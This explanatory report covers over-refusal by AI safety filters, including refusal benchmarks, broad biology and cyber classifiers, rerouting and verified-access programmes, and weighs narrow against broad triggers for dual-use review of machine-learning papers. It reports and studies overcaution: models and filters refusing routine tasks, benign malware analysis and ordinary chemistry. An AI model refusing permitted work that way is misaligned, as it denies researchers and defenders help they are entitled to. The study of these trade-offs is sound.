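In a second version of the test, the agents judged whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 then rejected 20% of Routine tasks by its own judgement, on top of the 40% that the filter stopped. On the Red-Team tasks, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6%, up from 13% in the first version. A refusal counted as correct only if it named the right kind of risk. These figures are preliminary because the filters left few runs to study. Still, asking GPT-5.5 to look for hazards made it reject many more legitimate tasks and find only a few more dangerous ones.

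### Why a raw refusal rate misleads

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026), an earlier benchmark, varies the subject of a request but keeps the task the same. It has 141 protein-design prompts in 47 groups of three, with the prompts in each group labeled benign, borderline and dual-use. In one group, the benign prompt asks for a protein that binds to a human protein, the borderline prompt for one that binds to a tuberculosis protein, and the dual-use prompt for one that binds to a toxin from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*.

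The 19 models refused anywhere from 0.1% to 94.6% of the same prompts. But a high refusal rate could mean that a model is good at spotting danger or that it refuses nearly everything. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used a statistic called Youden's J:

J = recall − false-positive rate

Suppose one model refuses every dual-use prompt, half of the borderline ones and no benign ones, while a second model refuses half of the prompts at random. Both have an overall refusal rate of 50%, but the first has a J of 1 and the second has a J of 0, the same as a model that refuses everything or nothing.

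The real rankings differed in the same way. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but was only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It was no better than they were at catching dual-use prompts, so it was evidently refusing more harmless ones. A low refusal rate wasn't always a good sign either, since three models failed to refuse even a separate set of 15 prompts that every model was supposed to refuse. Nine of 18 models often answered dual-use prompts with a warning and partial help, which a simple count of refusals misses.

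The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the others, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 78 after accounting for the small number of models. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which again suggests a filter rather than case-by-case reasoning. Refusal rates also depended on the instructions given to the model. In a smaller check with four alternative wordings, the rates for three non-Anthropic models varied by 27 to 87 percentage points.

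Even J has a weakness, because the benchmark assigns prompts to its dual-use tier mostly from lists. A prompt is in that tier if its target protein comes from a select agent or an organism that needs the highest level of containment, or if a database labels the protein a toxin. J therefore measures whether a model treats listed organisms and toxins differently from human proteins, but not whether its refusals were right. For example, a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin could be the start of a treatment. Recognising a listed name is also much easier than finding the hidden hazards in the July test, and the models did worse on those.

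### Fable 5 and its biology filter

Neither benchmark tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with its broadest filters yet. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When the filter blocks a query, a less capable Claude model answers instead. A year earlier, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quoted the company as trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses.

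On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the filter. Fable 5 could now help people understand symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

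Most of the improvement therefore came from the easiest cases, such as distinguishing a question about a blood test from a question about a virus. Success on these cases doesn't show that a filter can distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology. Paper review would involve almost none of the easy cases, because people don't submit personal medical questions to machine learning conferences.

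The 85% is a relative reduction, not a false-positive rate. If "almost all" meant that the original filter rerouted 95% of harmless biology questions, an 85% cut would still leave about 14% of them rerouted. The announcement doesn't give the share rerouted before or after the cut.

A published refusal rate that covers all of a model's traffic can hide a much higher rate among biology questions. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that an earlier filter for weapons-related questions raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points across ordinary use. If, hypothetically, 2% of that traffic was about biology and all the extra refusals fell there, the filter would have stopped 19% of biology questions.

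### The cyber filter

Anthropic divides security requests into four categories. The table shows how it intended Fable 5 to handle each one when the model returned to general use in July.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Blocked |
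| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Many allowed, but "a large fraction" blocked |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allowed, apart from false alarms |

A "cyber" label on papers would cover work in all four rows. The second row is the hardest to judge from text alone because, as Anthropic points out, a legitimate penetration test and a real attack can involve the same steps. The difference is who carries out those steps and whether they have permission.

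Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) introduced a stricter version of the filter on 30 June and admitted that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, although it still sends penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs to a weaker model. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the reduction came from the policy change and how much from fewer mistakes.

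### What rerouting costs

Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Fable with strong safeguards and Mythos with more permissive ones for approved users. The difference between their scores gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards lower performance. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on scientific research tasks in November and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That gap is well within the margin of error Anthropic gave for the same test in September. The gap was larger on a coding test in September, where Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%.

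These gaps are small partly because another capable model completes most of the rerouted tasks. They are also averages over many subjects, and the loss is concentrated in a few, including molecular design. In laboratory tests that Anthropic reported in September, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets worked as binders, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. Protein designers without approval can't use that ability, while physicists with the same subscription may never notice the filter. A "bio" trigger would also affect researchers in some subjects much more than others.

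False alarms can disrupt long automated tasks more than single questions. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of tasks would have at least one. Weidener and colleagues cite a test in which three of six leading models refused every task that involved running protein-design tools. False alarms wouldn't compound this way in paper review, because each paper would normally go through the trigger once.

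### Complaints from scientists and defenders

Anthropic acknowledges that "many users have complained" that Fable's safeguards are too broad. When Fable 5 launched, AI researchers immediately protested against the rerouting of biology, chemistry and security questions, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The August and September updates removed some of these blocks, but professional biologists got help through a separate approval programme.

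Some complaints describe exactly what was stopped. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes asking Claude Code to help analyse Shai-Hulud, a worm that searches for Claude Code's own files, to find out which files it looked at and where it sent the stolen data. Claude Code refused and linked to an application form for security professionals. Anthropic's later list for Fable 5 counts this kind of malware analysis as benign, but its *Cyber Verification Program* warned in October that Anthropic's filters may still interrupt malware analysis by people without approval.

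*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a similar block on another security practitioner, who had more success with the same programme. A few days after applying, they received approval for dual-use security work, though not for things like writing ransomware.

Biologists and chemists have had such problems for longer. Noever and McKee (2025) began *Forbidden Science* partly because Anthropic's safeguards blocked any discussion of chemical methods for recycling plastic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of their 512 questions, which were mostly about controlled drugs, while a Mistral model refused none. Weidener and colleagues describe sending the same routine prompts to two companies' models in the same week and getting useful answers from one and refusals from the other.

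These accounts can't show how common the problem is, since people whose requests go through rarely write about it. They do show that users may have trouble predicting when a request will be blocked. Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger the filters on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, because they check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Similarly, a trigger that searched whole papers for keywords could flag a paper because of the titles in its reference list.

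### Verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI now relax their filters for people whose identity and work they have checked. This helps when the text of a request is ambiguous, because the company can also consider who sent it.

Anthropic's security programme has had three levels since 6 October, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest level, Defense Access, and the highest requires an in-depth review with the US government. Anthropic may turn down an organisation if it can't confirm the organisation's identity, if the organisation's main business isn't defence against attacks, or if most of its customers are military, intelligence or police. Anthropic doesn't say there how many applicants it has refused.

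Biologists waited longer for access to the most capable models. By September, three months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its life-sciences programme for Mythos 5.1, again in partnership with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, after checks on their biosafety and security. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. For security work, HaystackID reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model, to vetted defenders including Cisco and Intel in May 2026.

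Verification works best for established organisations. A graduate student with a new idea about toxins may have no institution willing to apply, or may work at one without an OpenAI contract. Like the Wassenaar exemptions, verified access is hard to apply to published papers.

### Why companies accept false alarms

The companies mainly argue that missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic, while a false alarm is only annoying. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, the company adds that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and that some good research starts with something dangerous. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from work on snake venom. Anthropic also says that waiting for a more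 precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

There is some evidence for the concern. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Knowing that the users were scientists would not have been enough to decide whether to help them. But we can't tell from five cases how many harmless requests the filters stopped for each worrying one.

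The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. If c is the cost of a false alarm and H is the cost of missing a hazardous request, then for small probabilities it makes sense to block a request when:

chance that the request is hazardous > c ÷ H

If failing to block a hazardous request does a million times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one, a company should block any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being hazardous. This policy can be sensible even though nearly all the requests it blocks will be legitimate.

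Paper review would have a higher threshold, because each false alarm takes hours of an expert's time and may delay an author by weeks. Suppose that burden is 1,000 times that of rerouting a question, and a miss does the same harm as before. The threshold then rises to one in 1,000. In the invented pool of 10,000 papers used earlier, the broad trigger needed nearly 1,000 extra flags for each additional hazardous paper it caught, so it would be roughly as good as the narrow one. The broad trigger would be better if a missed paper does more harm than a missed request, because anyone can read the paper for years afterwards, while the narrow one would be better if reviews are more burdensome than assumed or if tired reviewers miss some of the hazardous papers they are sent.

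## Would a narrower trigger catch the hazardous papers?

A narrower trigger would probably catch most of the hazardous papers that experts already know how to describe, in a small fraction of the reviewing time. It would do worse on kinds of hazard that nobody has thought of yet, which supporters of broad triggers worry about most.

### The case for breadth

In 2022 Urbina and three colleagues described an experiment with a machine learning model that designed drugs. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the model's scoring normally penalised molecules likely to be toxic. The team reversed that penalty, and in under six hours the model proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and others were new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. The team published the result as a warning, without operational detail. They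 never made any of the molecules, so the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model, but not that the new molecules were toxic.

A pathogen list would not have flagged this paper, because it involved no pathogen and the new molecules could not have been on any list. A "bio" label would have flagged it if the label included chemistry. But by then the model already existed, and a paper introducing it would have looked like any other drug-discovery paper. To catch the problem earlier, a trigger would have to flag drug-discovery models in general, and a reviewer would have to think of reversing the score. Few reviewers would have thought of that before 2022, though a well-informed one would today.

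Biosecurity specialists have criticized lists for years. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier article's judgement that pathogen lists are "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. The 2014 US policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) sent even harmless projects on listed agents to a committee, but it would not have covered the mousepox experiment. Pannu and colleagues still think lists are useful for controlling access to whole organisms, where the identity of the organism matters.

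Another argument for breadth is that nobody can undo a publication. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reports on an April 2025 National Academies workshop on publishing computational biology, where many of the 250 participants stressed that release is instantly global and permanent. A month's review only delays a harmless paper, but a conference can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, so it is reasonable to accept many false alarms.

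The argument is weaker if the model is public before the review starts. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the workshop that developers can release a model's code, data and trained weights at any stage, and that many of them "don't care about publications". The National Academies' 2017 report on DURC quoted a similar warning that by the time scientists submit a manuscript, they may already have shared much of it in talks and conversations. A broader trigger at a conference would not help with either problem.

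Some hazards also build up across several papers. One workshop participant gave the example of a study that explains how to get from A to B, followed by another that covers B to C. Each could be harmless on its own even if getting from A to C is dangerous. A trigger limited to finished capabilities would flag neither paper, while a broad one would send both to review. However, the two papers might go to different reviewers in different years, so the broad trigger helps here only if reviewers can search a record of earlier cases.

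### Named capabilities instead of named pathogens

Pannu and colleagues would replace the list of pathogens with a list of things an AI model might be able to do. They started from the kinds of experiment that US policy already treated as worrying. Their earlier preprint, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), matches each of the seven DURC effects with examples for AI. In simplified form, some of them are:

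| Effect in DURC policy | Example of a corresponding AI capability |
|---|---|
| More harmful agent | Designing a pathogen's virulence |
| Defeating immunity or a vaccine | Generating viral variants that escape existing immunity |
| Resisting treatment or escaping detection | Generating sequences that DNA screening would miss |
| Greater stability or spread | Designing how a pathogen passes between hosts |
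| New hosts or tissues | Turning an animal pathogen into a human one |
| More susceptible population | Designing an agent that affects a particular group |
| Reviving an extinct agent | Giving step-by-step help with making a virus |

The capabilities count regardless of which pathogen is involved. Pannu and colleagues would give priority to capabilities that could help start a pandemic in people, or a similar event in animals, plants or the environment. They want developers to test models for these capabilities before release, against thresholds set in advance, with a specified response if a model crosses a threshold. In the preprint, they argue that testing for every possible biological misuse would be "infeasibly large" and would sacrifice too much knowledge and preparedness.

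This list was meant for testing models, and few papers come with the necessary tests. A conference would have to turn each capability into a question that a volunteer could answer from a draft. For example, the volunteer could be asked whether the method could help someone design a virus that escapes immunity, and whether the paper gives evidence that it works. A rule based on such questions would have flagged the mousepox experiment. It would also flag some datasets, because the preprint's list includes methods for producing large amounts of data on virulence or transmission, which others could use to train a model.

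The narrower trigger would still flag some ordinary work. One capability in the preprint is using a pathogen's genome to predict how an outbreak would spread, which public health agencies want to do.

A trigger based on the list from Pannu and colleagues, which they describe as illustrative, would probably miss papers on capabilities that nobody has listed. A conference that reviewed only the pandemic-related capabilities they prioritize would not review the toxic-molecule paper of 2022, because toxins don't spread from person to person. The list covers only biology, so security papers would need a separate list.

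### A domain and a result

A second narrow design keeps the "bio" and "cyber" labels but adds a condition, much as the 2012 policy did. A paper goes to review only if it is about biology or security and reports a specified result, such as a successful prediction of which mutations escape immunity. A volunteer can check both conditions from the abstract and results, without imagining what someone else might do with the method.

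The next table applies both rules to the papers discussed earlier, plus the one by Urbina and colleagues. The capability rule flags a paper if its method could plausibly provide one of the capabilities above. The result rule flags a biology paper only if it reports a test in which the model predicted or designed one of the seven effects. For security papers, the capability or result that counts is finding serious unknown flaws in widely used software, or exploiting flaws without human help. That wording is illustrative and loosely based on the AI companies' thresholds.

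| Paper or type of paper | Capability rule | Domain-plus-result rule |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (structure prediction) | No | No |
| DiffDock (docking) | No | No |
| Cancer-cell hypothesis model | No | No |
| Snake-venom binders | No | No |
| ESM3 (protein language model) | Probably | No |
| Bacteriophage genomes | Arguably | No |
| Evo 2 trained further on human viruses | Yes | Yes |
| EVEscape (viral mutations) | Yes | Yes |
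| AI-redesigned proteins and DNA screening | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic-molecule experiment | Yes | If "bio" includes chemistry |
| *Toxicity prediction* | Arguably | No |
| *Fuzzing* | Often | If it finds serious new flaws |
| *Malware classification* | No | No |
| *Vulnerability detection* | Often | If it finds serious new flaws |
| *Automated patching* | No | No |

A "bio" label would flag all nine of the individual biology papers from the earlier table. The capability rule flags between three and five, and the result rule flags three. Neither rule flags the snake-venom paper, which a keyword search for "toxin" would flag. The three papers that both rules flag are also useful to vaccine developers or DNA suppliers, so a reviewer might well approve all three, perhaps with limits on what the authors release.

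The two rules differ most on general tools. ESM3's developers reported a harmless new fluorescent protein, so the result rule passes the paper even though other people might use the model for something harmful. The result rule also misses a general-purpose agent that can design DNA fragments if its developers don't describe the work as biology. The capability rule could flag that agent because the rule doesn't depend on the paper's subject.

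The result rule also gives authors a reason not to look for hazards. A team that reports testing its protein model on dangerous viruses is sent to review, so it can avoid review by skipping the test. Even careful developers could avoid a flag by testing only on safer tasks. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESM3, told the workshop that the company demonstrates its models' abilities on "peaceful proxy" tasks, which are safe stand-ins for dangerous ones. A good rule would count a strong score on a proxy task as a result.

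### A line between designing and making

Another way to narrow a trigger is to flag a paper only if its authors made a biological agent or plan to. The July 2026 funding policy makes a similar distinction for computational research. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, explained the reasoning for such a distinction at the 2025 workshop. According to the National Academies, she described AI designs as hypotheses on a computer that become a concern as biological agents only when someone makes them physically.

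This makes sense for a funder, because the team that designs a virus may ask the same funder to pay for making it. But after publication, the person who makes the agent could be any reader. A trigger based on this line would not have flagged the toxic-molecule paper, EVEscape or the retrained Evo 2, none of which involved making a new pathogen or poison. If "agent" included any designed protein or virus, the trigger would flag the snake-venom treatment and the bacteriophages instead. At a machine learning conference, it would mostly flag teams that had tested their designs in a laboratory.

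Laboratory work remains a real obstacle, but the computing is getting easier for beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study with 57 participants, found a fourfold gain in accuracy for novices with language models. On three of the four task sets with an expert comparison, these novices beat experts who had only the internet. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. These results make laboratory controls more important. They also mean that more readers could use a published computational method, which is an argument against exempting such methods from review.

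### A cheap first look

A two-stage screen can start with a broad label and still reserve expert review for a few papers. The difficulty is choosing a first stage that doesn't discard the hazardous ones. Sharma and colleagues, who screened bioRxiv preprints with keywords and then a language model, acknowledge that keyword matching misses papers that express a relevant idea in different terms. Their keyword filter would probably have missed the toxic-molecule paper, which was about chemistry and didn't need to name a pathogen.

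Machine learning papers need a first stage of review based on what a method does. According to the National Academies, some workshop participants suggested one in which most research would pass quickly, but a "yes" to a question such as "Could this increase virulence?" would lead to deeper review. Several participants also thought that "casting the net broadly" might be useful if the check on low-risk work was light. This is arguably the best case for breadth, because the check applied broadly would take only minutes.

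A language model could answer the questions, but organisers should probably use more than one, since the two models in the bioRxiv study scored the same preprints very differently. They could send a paper to a human if any model flagged it, which would catch more hazards but create more work.

The second stage has its own problems. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, said opinions varied widely among reviewers of the study in which AI-redesigned proteins got past DNA screening, apparently depending on each reviewer's tolerance for risk. He said the most cautious reviewers can have too much influence, because authors may keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. Sofroniew had a better experience with ESM3. EvolutionaryScale asked outside experts to focus on concrete, immediate risks, and the experts reached agreement fairly easily. Narrow instructions in the second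 stage may therefore matter as much as a narrow trigger in the first, although reviewers who follow them could overlook a slower or stranger hazard.

### Asking the authors

Authors know their own work best, so a conference could ask them a few questions and audit a random sample of the answers. The World Health Organization met journal publishers and editors in September 2025, and its *Governance of dual-use research* lists author declarations among their existing practices. Springer's *Dual Use Research of Concern* policy tells authors to disclose whether a study is subject to consideration as DURC "where relevant regulations exist", so a company training a protein model without federal money might have nothing to disclose.

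The questions need to be specific. Sharma and colleagues describe a reporting framework that journals piloted from 2017 to 2019, in which authors disclosed DURC oversight in a free-text box with no structure for recording how anyone had assessed the risks. Many authors may also be unaware that their work raises dual-use concerns. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) cites research showing that few life scientists receive biosafety training or think about their own work in dual-use terms. Machine learning researchers have probably had even less preparation.

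Random audits would not make up for this. Suppose authors answer correctly for six of the ten hazardous papers in the invented pool of 10,000 and wrongly answer "no" for the other four. If auditors check 5% of the "no" answers at two hours each, they will spend about 1,000 hours and find, on average, 0.2 of the four, or one every five years for an annual conference. Audits are mainly useful for discouraging careless or dishonest answers, and they only do that if authors understand the questions and expect some consequence.

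Auditors could do better by choosing papers that resemble known hazards, such as a paper on a viral model whose authors answered "no" to every question. The audit would then become another two-stage screen, with the authors' answers as extra information.

### Exemptions for defenders

Exempting defensive work would remove many false alarms, especially in security. A conference could exempt papers on malware classifiers, patching systems and flaws that the manufacturer has already fixed, much as the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted vulnerability disclosure in 2017.

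A general exemption for defensive research would fail on papers that are both defensive and hazardous. The DNA-screening study was meant to fix a weakness, the team that retrained Evo 2 was testing a safety measure, and Urbina and colleagues published a warning. All three papers could have qualified for the exemption. The DNA-screening study would then not have gone through the long review that preceded its publication.

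Reviewing papers with a defensive purpose differently would be safer than exempting them from review. A conference could promise a fast decision and a presumption in favour of publication for these papers, and ask the reviewer only about details that would help an attacker before defenders could respond. A patch or an updated screening tool would normally resolve that concern.

### What would justify 2,900 more reviews?

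In the invented pool, the broad trigger catches three more hazardous papers than the narrow one and requires 2,900 more reviews, or about 970 for each extra hazardous paper. Let *h* be the expected harm prevented by catching one more hazardous paper, *r* the cost of a review and *d* the cost of delaying a paper. The broad trigger is worthwhile if:

3 × h > 2,900 × (r + d)

or, equivalently, if h is greater than about 970 × (r + d).

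The expected harm prevented is the size of a possible disaster multiplied by the chance that review prevents it. The table gives the smallest chance that would justify the extra reviews under three sets of assumed costs.

| Cost of each extra flag | Harm that each extra catch must prevent | Chance needed for a $1 billion harm | Chance needed for a $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (two hours at $100, harmless delay) | $190,000 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 5.2 million |
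| $1,200 (the same, plus $1,000 for delay) | $1.2 million | 1 in 860 | 1 in 860,000 |
| $6,200 (eight hours at $150, plus $5,000 for delay) | $6 million | 1 in 170 | 1 in 170,000 |

A trillion dollars is a plausible figure, since COVID-19 cost several trillion by most estimates. If catching a paper had a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a harm that large, it would be worth $10 million on average, more than any of the three thresholds. A broad trigger can therefore be worthwhile even if catching the extra papers almost never prevents harm. For a software flaw that could do $100 million of damage, catching a paper would need a more than one-in-100 chance of preventing the damage to justify the middle cost, which is much harder to believe for a typical security paper.

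The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows the chance that a catch would prevent a disaster, and it is easy to overestimate because several things must all be true. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone capable would try to misuse the paper, a 1% chance that they would succeed, a 10% chance that they could not have found the method elsewhere, and a 50% chance that the reviewer would notice the problem and stop it. The combined chance is one in 200,000. With a trillion dollars at stake, the catch is worth $5 million, enough to justify the broad trigger at the two lower costs but not at the highest. Reasonable people could easily put each of the first two chances at 0.1% instead, which lowers the value to $50,000, too little to justify the broad trigger at any cost in the table.

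The table also leaves out some drawbacks of the broad trigger. If it led authors to abandon 1% of the extra papers it flags, the field would lose 29 papers, almost ten for each hazardous one caught. Some of those might have helped with vaccines or treatments. At the workshop, the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall blamed gaps in knowledge about the H5N1 flu now circulating in birds and cows on the difficulty of doing research in the area.

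False alarms can also make people stop taking alarms seriously. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) gives the example of BioWatch, a US government programme for detecting the release of biological agents in cities. Naturally occurring microbes often set off its detectors, which undermined trust in the system. Authors and editors could likewise lose trust in a broad trigger.

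A bigger problem is that the calculation compares only two options. Suppose, as a third, that a trained reader spent ten minutes on each of the 3,000 papers the broad trigger flags and sent 200 of them, including nine of the ten hazardous ones, to a full two-hour review. The three rules would then compare as follows.

| Rule | Hours | Hazardous papers sent to full review | Extra hours per additional hazardous paper |
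|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | 200 | 7 | – |
| Broad label, ten-minute check, then review | 900 | 9 | 350 |
| Broad trigger with full review of everything | 6,000 | 10 | 5,100 |

On these figures, the first two additional hazardous papers take 350 hours each to catch, and the last one takes 5,100. A person who thinks a pandemic is at stake might still want to catch the last one. But most of the benefit of a broad trigger comes from looking briefly at many papers, and reading all of them closely adds little.

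The result assumes that the ten-minute check keeps nine of the ten hazardous papers, but that number is a guess. If the check kept only seven, it would take 700 more hours than the narrow trigger and catch no more of them. A conference could use planted papers to test this, too.

### Who favours which design?

Participants raised the tiered approach throughout the National Academies workshop. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argued for leaving low-risk tools open and applying progressively stricter access rules to riskier ones. She expected that this would not suppress research, because most computational tools aren't high-risk, but warned that it would take a lot of money, which universities and small companies don't have. Gitter wanted open science by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. Neither argued for a full review of everything labelled "bio". The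 workshop's report gives the views of individual participants, so it can't show how many biologists or machine learning researchers agree.

Pannu and colleagues want to use "a scalpel rather than an ax". Gronvall is more sceptical of restrictions in general and doubts that a single threshold for concern would work, which is why reviewers have mostly decided case by case. At the workshop, the strongest support for a broad trigger came from participants who worried that harmless pieces could combine into something hazardous, but even they mostly discussed light checks or earlier oversight.

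Journals would have to run many of these systems but are poorly prepared to do so. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the workshop that editors consult several experts in borderline cases but "don't really have a good general solution". The American Society for Microbiology is unusual in screening all its manuscripts. In the older survey of life-science journals described in *One Study, Two Paths*, one editor seemed to think a dual-use policy would mean using two methods of peer review.

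*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* reports a shortage of dual-use guidance at journals, especially for AI and medical research, and cites Hurst and Bobier's *Dual use research and artificial intelligence* (2025). A machine learning journal adopting a narrow trigger would therefore probably have to write its first dual-use policy at the same time. It would also have to persuade other outlets to do something similar, because an author who dislikes one journal's questions can post the paper elsewhere. The WHO meeting identified such alternative publication routes as a weakness.
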